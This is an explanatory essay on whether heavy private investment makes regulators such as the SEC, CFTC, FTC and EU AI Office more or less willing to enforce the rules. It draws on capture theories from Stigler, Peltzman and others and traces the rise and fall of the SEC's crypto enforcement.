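# How private investment in a technology affects regulators' willingness to enforce the rules

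## What is enforcement, and how could investors' money affect it?

Regulatory enforcement is how government deals with firms that may have broken the rules. A legislature passes a law, an agency writes more detailed rules under it, and the agency's staff then look for violations and decide how to respond. They may sue, settle or do nothing. An enforcement action is a formal step against a named party, such as a lawsuit, an administrative order or a settlement. Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act, or to stop acting, on a suspected violation that it has the power to pursue.

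Private capital is the money that venture funds, private equity firms, sovereign funds, corporations and other large investors put into companies. Large amounts have gone into a few new technologies, including cryptocurrency, prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens) and artificial intelligence. In each of these, regulators have had to decide how strictly to enforce the rules against firms whose products fit older rules badly. Whether the money itself changes those decisions is disputed. The question is hard to settle partly because officials make many of the important enforcement choices early and in private, and judges seldom review them.

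### Who enforces

Five enforcers matter most here.

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US markets in stocks, bonds and other investments.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices US markets in futures and other derivatives, including event contracts, the product that prediction markets trade.
- The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, protects competition and consumers across most of the US economy.
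- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the US states, and can sue under state law, sometimes where a federal agency has declined to.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

Each of the three federal commissions has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, but seats can stay empty. When the law firm Paul Weiss reviewed the CFTC's work in 2025, the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, was its only commissioner. One person may therefore make decisions that the law meant five people to share.

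### The ladder

The SEC's procedure is the best documented, and the other agencies work in roughly the same order. A case usually starts when staff read a tip, a referral from a stock exchange or a newspaper article, and ask a supervisor to open a "matter under inquiry". The SEC's Enforcement Manual sets a low bar for this because staff know very little at that point. Within about sixty days, they should either close the matter or turn it into a full investigation. A full investigation requires stronger reasons, such as signs of fraud, large losses or a practice that may be industry-wide. Officials can close a matter at this stage because it looks like a poor use of staff time, without concluding that the company did nothing wrong.

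Up to this point many companies can decline to answer questions. To compel documents and testimony, SEC staff need subpoenas, which require a "formal order". Until March 2025 the SEC's head of enforcement could issue a formal order alone. The commissioners then took that power back, according to the law firm Whiteford's *The SEC Rewrote Its Enforcement Manual*, so a subpoena now depends on a majority vote. The FTC (2025) has a looser rule: once the commission has passed a resolution covering the matter, any one commissioner can sign a subpoena. In consumer protection cases the FTC uses civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas but can also require a company to answer questions in writing. Officials can hold back at this stage by voting down a formal order, and staff who expect to lose the vote may never ask for one.

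If the evidence holds up, the staff send the company a notice of the charges they intend to recommend. The SEC and the CFTC both call it a Wells notice, after John Wells, who chaired the advisory committee behind the practice. At the SEC, the company normally gets four weeks to reply, in up to forty pages or twelve minutes of video, and can ask to meet a senior official. The arguments the SEC describes as helpful include those about litigation risk and "policy or programmatic concerns", so a company can argue that a case would be a mistake even if the agency might win it.

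The staff then send a recommendation to the commissioners, who vote in a closed meeting or one after another in writing and can reject it. If they agree, the case either settles or goes to litigation. In a typical FTC settlement, the company accepts an order without admitting liability, and the agency takes public comments for thirty days before making the order final. Settlement terms also leave a lot of room for leniency. SEC staff may recommend a smaller penalty, or none, for a company that reported itself or cooperated.

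A company that will not settle faces a lawsuit in federal court or a hearing before an administrative judge. The agency can still drop the case after filing it. In early 2025 the SEC dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. Fischman, Reisner and Carey, partners at Paul Weiss, describe that dismissal as a policy decision.

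Penalties are the most severe form of enforcement. An agency that wins a case may obtain a fine (lawyers say "civil penalty"), the surrender of illegal profits, or an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change a practice. Not every agency can use every enforcement tool. The FTC usually cannot obtain a fine for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The company must have violated an earlier order, a specific rule, or a statute that carries its own penalty.

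The heaviest sanction is to shut a firm out of its market. In 2025 the CFTC obtained an order against Agridime, a cattle investment business that it accused of paying earlier customers with later customers' money. The order required $102.9 million in restitution and banned the firm from registering with the CFTC or trading in any market it regulates. AI developers in the United States hold no comparable federal licence that an agency could take away. The nearest equivalent is in Europe. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office began with one of its milder measures, sending formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's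 first requests for information*, reads the requests as a sign of active enforcement.

### Why holding back is usually lawful

In the United States, a person who thinks that an agency should have acted has little recourse. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose it had never approved them for. The agency refused. An appeals court ordered it to fulfill its statutory function, but the Supreme Court reversed that order.

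Justice William Rehnquist, writing for eight of the nine justices, gave several reasons for presuming that courts may not review an agency's refusal to enforce. The agency must weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the staff, and it can do this better than judges. An agency that does nothing also uses no coercive power over the liberty or property that courts most often protect. Finally, a refusal to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive branch.

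The presumption has limits. Congress can remove the discretion by writing a duty to enforce into the statute, as it did in a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue if an investigation finds probable cause to believe that a union election broke the rules. Rehnquist also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its responsibilities. Justice William Brennan, who joined the opinion, added that courts could still intervene if an official declined to enforce the law in return for a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring to an agency that gave a sensible reason.

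Most of what people suspect about investors' money falls between a bribe and an honest judgment about priorities. If officials go easy on an industry because they fear that a lawsuit would drive investment abroad, a court would probably treat that fear as one more factor for the agency to weigh, unless a statute requires action. Even a plaintiff with a good argument may not get into court. According to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, the Supreme Court has severely limited standing, the right to sue, for people who challenge government inaction.

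Forbearance is also hard to see. SEC and FTC investigations are normally nonpublic. When SEC staff drop a case, they usually send the company a letter, which the agency says does not exonerate anyone, but they generally don't tell the public. *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reports that in April 2026 the SEC disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without action in a year. The number was 1,095. Many of those probably deserved closing, but nobody outside the agency can tell which.

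### What "investors' money" means

Three common measures of private capital are the sum a company has raised, its valuation and who its backers are. The sum raised is cash the company can spend, including on lawyers. Valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, so if they pay $1 billion for a 5% stake, they value it at $20 billion. Valuation is a better guide than the sum raised to how much investors stand to lose if a regulator shuts the business down. The backers matter because officials may worry more about losses to a public pension fund or a friendly government's sovereign fund than about the same losses to a few wealthy individuals.

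People often confuse private capital with company size, political spending, or personal ties to officials. Size is measured by revenue, customers and staff, and a young company can raise billions while it has little of each. The distinction matters for the EU's fines on AI providers, which are capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €200 million in turnover, 3% is €6 million, so the cap is €15 million, even if investors have put in €15 billion.

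Lobbying and campaign money is what companies, trade groups or investors spend to influence officials and elections. An old industry can spend heavily on it without any venture funding, and a well-funded start-up can spend nothing. Personal ties are separate from both political spending and investment. Before Paul Atkins became SEC chairman in April 2025, he founded and ran Patomak Global Partners, a consulting firm that, as Fischman and colleagues note, focused on digital assets. That connection would exist however much money crypto firms had raised, and it is not by itself evidence of favoritism.

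The distinctions matter most when a researcher tries to measure how investment affects enforcement, because different causes can look much the same from outside. Suppose a company raises $5 billion and spends some of it on lobbyists, who persuade a regulator to drop a case. The capital affected enforcement through lobbying, so a researcher who compares only companies with equal lobbying budgets will miss the effect. Now suppose instead that the company's founders were politically connected all along, and that their connections both attracted the investors and protected the company. In that case the capital had no effect on enforcement, but a researcher who ignores the connections will conclude that it did.

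### Three possible answers

Large investments might reduce enforcement. Officials may hesitate to damage an industry that many people now depend on, or to take on a firm that can afford to fight for years. If so, well-funded firms should face fewer cases, or cases with weaker outcomes, than poorly funded firms that did the same thing.

Investors' money might also increase enforcement. It makes a company grow faster and get noticed, and agencies look for important cases. When SEC supervisors pick their top five investigations, they consider whether the harm to investors may be widespread, whether the matter could send a strong deterrent message, and whether it involves a systemically important part of the market. A company that has just raised billions and signed up millions of customers fits those criteria much better than an obscure one.

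Investors' backing may instead have no effect of its own. For example, a new president might appoint commissioners who treat rich and poor firms in an industry alike, and an investment boom might happen to come at the same time. Different answers can also be true at different stages of enforcement. Large backing could plausibly bring a company more inquiries but make each one less likely to end in a fine.

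### Why falling case numbers do not settle it

It is tempting to test all this by counting cases. The trouble is that a count is the product of several things:

cases = violations × share that the agency notices × share of those that it pursues

If companies commit 200 violations, and an agency notices half of them and pursues 40% of those it notices, it brings 40 cases. If the number of cases drops to 20, companies may have halved their violations by complying better, or a change in the law may have made half of the old conduct legal. The agency may have lost staff and noticed half as many violations. Or new leaders may have decided to pursue 20% of the violations noticed instead of 40%. Only the last change, in the share pursued, is forbearance, and even then the new leaders may have had reasons unrelated to investors.

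The SEC's recent record shows how hard it can be to explain changes in enforcement. The agency reported 456 actions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and, as the SEC (2026) announced in November, 348 for the year after. Fischman and colleagues point to a 15% smaller workforce, a change of leadership, new priorities and a 43-day government shutdown, though the shutdown began after fiscal 2025 had ended and so cannot explain that year's figure. In its fiscal 2025 results, the SEC (2026) instead argued that the previous leadership had rushed out cases before the January 2025 inauguration, and that the fraud cases it now prefers can take two years or more to produce results. If that is right, a year's filings partly reflect decisions made a year or two earlier, which makes them hard to line up with a funding boom. The SEC has an interest in playing down counts when its own are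 falling, but its point about delay is fair.

Dollar totals are no better as a measure of enforcement. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but $14.9 billion of that came from a single judgment over the financier Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

An agency may also bring few cases because it is small or new. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's model evaluation unit at 36 just before its powers began. If that unit brings few cases in its first years, its size will be a plausible alternative to any explanation based on the developers' investors. Comparing heavily funded firms with thinly funded ones that face the same rules and officials in the same year would better show whether investment affects enforcement.

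## Why might heavy investment make a regulator hold back, and why might it do the opposite?

Researchers have offered several reasons why private investment might make regulators enforce rules less strictly, and a few why it might make them stricter. Most of them wrote about prices, licences or accounting and said little about lawsuits, so their ideas need some adapting to apply to enforcement.

### A few large stakes against many small losses

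In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. In his account, political parties need votes and resources, so they provide regulation in exchange for campaign contributions, fundraising help and work for the party. Many economists had previously seen regulation as a way to protect the public that occasionally went wrong.

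Voters put up with this because their individual losses are too small to be worth discovering. Suppose four funds each have $500 million in a company whose main product breaks the law, and they will lose the whole $2 billion if a regulator acts. The product costs 250 million people $10 each, or $2.5 billion in all, so the public loses more than the funds gain. Still, each fund could sensibly spend millions of dollars on lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $10. The four funds can also easily agree to split the bill. If a few citizens paid for a campaign, everyone else would benefit without contributing, so most people would wait for others to act.

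This argument depends mostly on how much the backers stand to lose, and less on how much cash the company has. Stigler pointed out that if political action is an investment, a group's income limits it only when capital markets are imperfect, because otherwise a group that expected a good return could raise the money. By that logic, a high valuation should protect a company more than a large sum raised. But start-ups often have trouble raising money, so cash may matter for them.

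The evidence in Stigler's article is mixed. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul business from the railroads. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where the roads were better, and where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. His test of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists gave much weaker results, and more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. Both tests concern how states wrote their rules, so they don't show whether agencies were lenient with anyone who broke them.

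Industries also don't get everything they pay for, and Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why. Peltzman's regulator sets a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers vote, and rises with profit, because the industry rewards its friends. Profit itself depends on the price. At the best price for the regulator,

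support lost from a slightly higher price = support gained from the extra profit it brings

Consumers dislike every price rise, so the left side is always above zero. The right side must be too, which means that a slightly higher price would still increase profit. The regulator therefore sets the price below the level that would maximise the industry's profit, unless consumers have no political weight.

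The compromise can cost the industry little. Suppose profit is p × (100 − p), where p is the price, so profit peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. If the regulator's political support equals profit minus 20 times the price, the regulator does best with a price of 40. Profit is then 2,400, so the industry loses 4% of its profit while consumers pay 20% less. Near the top of the profit curve, raising the price further adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys every voter. If the regulator gives profit twice as much weight, the best price rises to 45, still below 50.

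Pressure from wealthy investors should make a regulator tolerate more lawbreaking, but not all of it. The regulator should be least tolerant where voters notice the harm. For example, an agency might drop a registration case, which alleges that a firm sold a product or ran a market without the required licence, but still bring a fraud case with thousands of angry victims.

### What only the agency knows

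Voters in Peltzman's model can see the price, but outsiders can seldom see why an agency closed an investigation. Laffont and Tirole (1988) built a theory of capture on that kind of secrecy in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the working paper behind a well-known 1991 article. Their model has a firm that may be efficient or inefficient, an agency that sometimes finds out which, and a Congress that pays the firm and relies on the agency's report. An efficient firm gains if Congress stays ignorant, because Congress then pays it more than it needs. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can falsely report that it found nothing, so the firm has a reason to reward it for staying silent.

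The reward need not be a bribe. The paper also lists future jobs, friendships, a firm's restraint in criticising the agency in public, and help for the politicians who oversee it. Such favours are less efficient than cash, so the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. Congress can make the deal pointless if

(1 + λ) × the agency's bonus for revealing evidence ≥ the firm's gain from silence

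If λ is 1 and the regulator's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, a bonus of $5 million is enough. If silence is worth $1 billion, the bonus has to be $500 million, and no government pays its agencies bonuses that large. Heavy investment raises the value of silence to the firm. It may also lower λ, because a start-up with a fast-rising valuation can legally offer former officials jobs that come with shares.

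Congress can instead reduce what the firm stands to gain from influencing the agency by giving the agency less discretion. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does this to some extent, and the firm earns less profit than it would if nobody could influence the agency. They conclude that "an interest group may be hurt by its own power". The closest equivalent in enforcement is a statute that requires an agency to sue, like the one on union elections. But the model assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. If investors also influence Congress, then Congress has no reason to write such a statute.

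No reward changes hands in the model's main solution, because Congress has made the deal not worth doing. So we can infer little from a lack of bribes about whether firms have influence.

The hope of a later job, known as the revolving door, is probably the most familiar of these channels. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers who control contractors too firmly may damage their chances of a second career. The same hope can also make regulators tougher. Law firms want people who can build difficult cases, so an ambitious government lawyer might prefer to win a big case before leaving.

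### Leniency without a reward

An official may go easy on an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that interest groups can shape how regulators think, and so get the results of capture without appealing to anyone's self-interest. According to ProMarket's summary, regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Venture capital could plausibly influence regulators in all three ways. Status may matter most, because when famous investors value a company at $20 billion, officials can see that those investors believe in it.

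Kwak draws the examples from US banking before the 2008 financial crisis. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its credit card business, applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Later, the Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection laws against some lenders owned by bank holding companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a bank, backdate new capital to look healthier than it was.

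It is hard to prove that culture caused any of this. A regulator who has always believed in light regulation would make the same choices without ever meeting a banker, and Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, went further and conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to separate the effect of investors' money from that of elections, since a new president may appoint people who already agree with the industry.

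### Governments that need the investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that business could have power over government without lobbying, bribing or befriending anybody. Governments need jobs and growth, and in a market economy private firms decide whether to provide them. As Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. Firms don't have to threaten officials, who can work out the consequences themselves. Political scientists call this structural power. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees this power in the relationship between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a large factory.

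The theory of structural power links private capital to regulators holding back most directly, because it holds that the government depends on the investment itself. A company's structural power depends on whether it can really take its money elsewhere. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014) compared the two countries' bailouts in the 2008 crisis. HSBC could refuse the British government's capital because it earned most of its income outside Britain. Healthy American banks that didn't want public money took it anyway, because they depended on the US market and would have to deal with US regulators afterwards. A company that needs American customers may likewise be less able to threaten to leave than its valuation suggests. It also can't easily move offices or factories it has already built, although officials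 may still worry about losing the next ones.

Culpepper's earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), studied fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. It found that managers usually got their way while few voters were paying attention, but that their advantage shrank when the subject became prominent. Heavy investment can therefore weaken an industry's influence over regulators if it draws public attention to the technology.

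### Defendants who can fight, and firms that grow first

Regulators may also avoid rich defendants simply because they are expensive to sue. Suppose an agency has twenty lawyer-years available. It can bring twenty small cases and win eighteen, or bring one case against a company that has raised billions, with a 60% chance of winning. Officials who care about the number of wins will choose the small cases, even if they have no sympathy for the large company. The company may deter a suit without spending anything, because a large funding round already shows that it could fight for years.

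In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry describe companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company enters a market where its product is illegal or its legal status is unclear, uses venture capital to grow quickly, and then asks its customers to press politicians to change the law. Venture capital suits this strategy because it pays for growth before the company makes a profit, and because venture investors expect many of their companies to fail anyway.

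In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing firms. Uber added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits it expected under the limit, and the city shelved the plan within days. The city did impose a cap in 2018, but by then far more New Yorkers used the service. Holding back early can make later enforcement much harder for a regulator, because it would anger millions of customers rather than a handful of investors.

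### Why money might bring more enforcement

Growth also attracts political attention. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978), Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that politicians can win support by attacking companies that look too profitable, so large companies should prefer accounting methods that make their profits look smaller. Researchers now call this the political-cost hypothesis. Watts and Zimmerman tested it on corporate submissions about a proposal to adjust US company accounts for inflation, and found that the largest firms tended to support the proposal when it would lower their reported profits.

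Heavily funded start-ups seem to do the reverse. They publicise high valuations, which help them hire staff and attract more investors but may also draw regulators' interest. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because it examined the size of established companies rather than private capital, and measured what companies feared rather than what regulators did.

An agency can also deter more firms by suing a famous company. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, people weigh the expected penalty against the expected gain, and a case against a well-known company changes many more people's expectations than a case against an obscure one. Suppose that, for the agency with twenty lawyer-years, each small win persuades ten other firms to obey the law, while a win against the famous company persuades 400. The small cases bring 180 firms into compliance, and the big case, with a 60% chance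 of success, brings in 240 on average. But if losing the big case would lead 200 firms to stop complying, its average effect falls to 160, and the small cases become the better choice. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much a defeat would reduce compliance, which is hard to estimate in advance.

Investment also makes a company more worth suing. If a court orders a bankrupt fraudster to repay $100 million, victims may receive almost none of it, whereas a company that has just raised $5 billion can pay. Its investors may also push it to settle quickly, since a lawsuit can delay the next funding round or a stock market listing.

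Rival industries give regulators another reason to act. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A start-up is such a newcomer. The taxi companies that had paid for licences were well organised and wanted cities to enforce the rules against Uber.

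Gary Becker generalised the point in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). Favours to one group usually cost other groups more than the winners gain, because taxes and subsidies distort what people do. As the waste grows, the losers have more reason to oppose the favour, and the winners gain less for each dollar they spend on lobbying for it. Forbearance resembles a subsidy to firms that break a rule, and firms that have paid to comply bear part of the cost. Becker's model implies that the most harmful kinds of forbearance should meet the most resistance, provided that the victims can organise. Rival firms can do so, but the 250 million people who lose $10 each probably can't.

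Adding a pressure group can make enforcement worse. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm wants to hide how efficient it is, and environmentalists want it to produce less. Both gain when the agency conceals the firm's efficiency, so the environmentalists add to the pressure to conceal it.

A boom may also make regulators stricter. Peltzman concluded that when growing demand raises an industry's profits without the regulator's help, the regulator would pass some of the gain to consumers. In a recession, it would protect producers instead. If enforcement follows the same pattern, regulators are more likely to hold back after investment stops, when firms are fragile and officials don't want to be responsible for their collapse.

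### When leniency counts as capture

It is common to call any leniency towards a rich industry regulatory capture, usually with Stigler in mind, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the 1971 article never used the phrase. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, want a stricter definition. For them, regulatory capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

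- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change

A motive is not enough to prove capture, and neither is the fact that the industry benefited. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is only a prediction by an interested observer, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of early capture. Scholars disagree even about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro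 describes it as an abject failure by a regulator over which companies had considerable influence, while Carpenter and Moss treat capture of the energy regulators as plausible but not proven.

Stigler mainly worried about rules that protect an industry from competitors. Forbearance fits better with what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which organised firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think deregulation that voters have approved through elections is less likely to qualify than deregulation an agency starts itself. Structural power does not count as capture if the industry did nothing and officials held back because they feared job losses. An agency's reluctance to sue rich defendants does not count either, unless the defendants set out to frighten it. So investors' money could reduce enforcement without capture.

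Carpenter and Moss accept that the strict test will miss some real cases. This problem is worse for enforcement than for rule-writing, because a successful effort to stop an investigation may leave no public trace. The fact that a case doesn't meet the test is therefore weak evidence that the industry is innocent.

A regulator can also hold back because that is the right policy. Kwak criticises the banking regulators but offers two defences of them: a reasonable decision can turn out badly, and in many disputes the officials' view of the public interest was plausible at the time. Some sincerely expected freer banks to offer cheaper credit. This defence is stronger for new technologies, since a rule written for an older product may forbid something useful, and a lawsuit can destroy a young company before anyone learns whether its product was harmful. The risk of capture also doesn't mean that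 the public would be better off with no regulation. According to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

Large investments in a company are weaker evidence of demand for its product than they seem, because part of the company's valuation may come from the expectation that regulators will leave it alone. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion if the regulator enforces a rule and $10 billion if it doesn't. If investors put the chance of enforcement at 60%, they should value the company at $5.2 billion. If a friendlier regulator takes office and the chance drops to 20%, the value rises to $8.4 billion. Investment and forbearance have then increased together because investors expected more forbearance.

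### How to tell the theories apart

Most of these theories predict some leniency towards well-funded firms, so finding leniency does little to show which is right. They differ on where leniency should appear and what should make it go away.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Concentrated stakes (Stigler) | A company with four large backers gets more leniency than an equally valuable one with thousands of small shareholders |
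| Profit against votes (Peltzman) | Leniency stops where voters feel the harm, and grows in a recession |
| Hidden information (Laffont and Tirole) | Agencies are lenient where only they hold the evidence, and strict where the evidence is public |
| Cultural capture (Kwak) | Leniency follows status and friendships, even for officials who never want a job in the industry |
| Structural power (Lindblom, Culpepper) | Firms that never lobby benefit too, and benefit most if their investment could easily go abroad |
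| Cost of litigation | Agencies avoid rich defendants in every industry, and a larger legal budget reduces the gap |
| Growing first (Pollman and Barry) | Protection depends on the number of loyal customers, and ends in a change to the law |
| Political costs (Watts and Zimmerman) | Investigations increase after a company announces a large funding round, even if its conduct has not changed |
| Famous defendants | Agencies pick well-known firms for new legal questions, where a win would guide many others |
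| Rival pressure (Becker) | Well-funded firms face more enforcement when they threaten an organised older industry |

An election should affect enforcement differently from all of these. New leaders who simply dislike a set of rules will drop cases against rich and poor firms alike soon after taking office.

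## What happened to the SEC's crypto cases as the industry grew?

The SEC brought more and more cases against crypto firms until 2023, then dropped many of the largest within two years. Wealthy investors backed the industry the whole time, so their money alone doesn't seem to explain why enforcement rose and then fell.

### The count rises

The SEC brought its first crypto case in July 2013 and had brought only eleven by the end of 2017. That year it turned its attention to initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling new digital tokens to the public. The yearly figures below come from *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, a report by Cornerstone Research, which supplies economic analysis for lawsuits, and from the report's update for 2025. They include lawsuits and administrative proceedings but not trading suspensions.

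| Year | New SEC crypto actions | Chairman for most of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | Jay Clayton |
| 2019 | 19 | Jay Clayton |
| 2020 | 29 | Jay Clayton |
| 2021 | 20 | Gary Gensler |
| 2022 | 30 | Gary Gensler |
| 2023 | 47 | Gary Gensler |
| 2024 | 33 | Gary Gensler |
| 2025 | 13 | Paul Atkins |

Donald Trump appointed Jay Clayton to chair the SEC in his first term, and Joe Biden appointed Gary Gensler. They ran the agency for almost the same length of time, but it brought 70 crypto actions under Clayton and 125 under Gensler.

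Venture funds put record sums into crypto companies in 2021 and 2022, and the money didn't stop the SEC from suing. It is harder to say whether the money prompted the lawsuits. The exchange FTX, which investors had valued at $32 billion in January 2022, collapsed that November, and a scandal of that size would have led to more cases under almost any chairman. The SEC had also nearly doubled its crypto unit, to about 50 people. The number of cases peaked in 2023, after investment had fallen steeply, but many of the cases filed that year probably began during the boom because they take a long time to prepare.

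According to Cornerstone Research, 66% of the SEC's crypto actions under Gensler alleged fraud, compared with 54% under Clayton. Gensler's critics still often describe his cases as disputes over paperwork. Some of the cases without a fraud claim were against the industry's best-known companies, and those caused most of the political trouble.

In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance, the largest crypto exchange in the world, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States, on consecutive days. The Coinbase suit was a registration case. The Binance suit also included a fraud claim, that companies related to Binance had misled customers about their efforts to prevent manipulative trading. Venture capitalists had funded Coinbase for years, and investors valued it at about $86 billion when it went public in April 2021. Binance had grown mostly on its own revenue. Its first big institutional investor,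 the Abu Dhabi firm MGX, put in $2 billion in March 2025, while the SEC's lawsuit was still pending.

### When is a token a security?

Both lawsuits depended on whether the tokens traded on the exchanges were securities, the legal category that includes stocks and bonds. If they were, the exchanges had to register with the SEC and make extensive disclosures. The industry argued that most tokens were not securities and needed their own rules, which did not yet exist.

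US courts decide whether a deal is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, using a test from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to tend the trees for the buyers. A deal qualifies if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC first applied the test to tokens in a report of July 2017. A year later William Hinman, a senior SEC official, said that neither Bitcoin nor Ether was a security, because their networks were decentralised. That left open the status of thousands of other tokens, many of which had a company behind them.

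One of those companies was Ripple Labs, which Clayton's SEC sued in December 2020 for selling its token, XRP, without registering the sales. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that whether the sales were investment contracts depended on how Ripple had sold the token. Institutions that bought XRP directly from Ripple could reasonably expect the company to use their money to make the token more valuable, so those sales were investment contracts. People who bought it on an exchange didn't know whether their money was going to Ripple or to another trader, so they had no such reason to rely on the company, and those sales were not.

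The decision gave large institutions the protection of securities law and withheld it from ordinary buyers, an odd result for a law meant to protect the public. Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, rejected the distinction within weeks in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had collapsed in 2022. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the Coinbase case go forward, and she later allowed Coinbase to ask an appeals court to rule on the legal question before trial. The question was still unsettled when the administration changed in January 2025, but the SEC had done reasonably well in the trial courts.

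In May 2024 a federal judge in Utah dismissed the SEC's case against a company known as DEBT Box. The agency had requested the dismissal after the judge sanctioned it for misleading the court. Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, complained more broadly that the agency had for years left the industry unsure how to comply, so that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried".

### The Bitcoin funds

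While the SEC was suing the exchanges, it also had to decide whether to allow spot Bitcoin funds. These hold Bitcoin itself, and their shares trade on a stock exchange, so people can invest through an ordinary brokerage account. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, applied to launch one in June 2023, about a week after the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase. The agency had rejected more than 20 such proposals since 2018.

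Another asset manager, Grayscale, had sued the SEC in June 2022 for turning down its application. In August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for Grayscale. It found that the SEC had not adequately explained why a spot fund was different from the Bitcoin futures funds it had approved, since futures prices closely follow Bitcoin's. In January 2024 the commissioners approved 11 spot funds by three votes to two, with Gensler joining the two Republicans. He said the decision covered only "one non-security commodity, bitcoin" and did not signal the agency's view of any other token.

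The SEC approved spot bitcoin funds after years of refusals, and Grayscale's lawsuit seems to have mattered more to that decision than BlackRock's application. Grayscale sued a year before BlackRock applied, and after the court ruled for Grayscale, the SEC would have needed a new reason to say no. BlackRock's application may have made a further refusal more awkward. The SEC was not declining to enforce a rule when it approved the funds, since the applicants were asking for permission and had not broken one. In the rest of 2024 it kept suing crypto firms, and it obtained the largest crypto settlement in its history, $4.55 billion from Terraform.

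### The reversal

The commissioners had disagreed about crypto long before the 2024 election. Among crypto actions with public votes, Cornerstone Research classed 54% under Gensler as majority decisions, compared with 27% under Clayton. Peirce and her fellow Republican Mark Uyeda repeatedly published dissents, from which readers could have guessed how the commission would act under Republican control.

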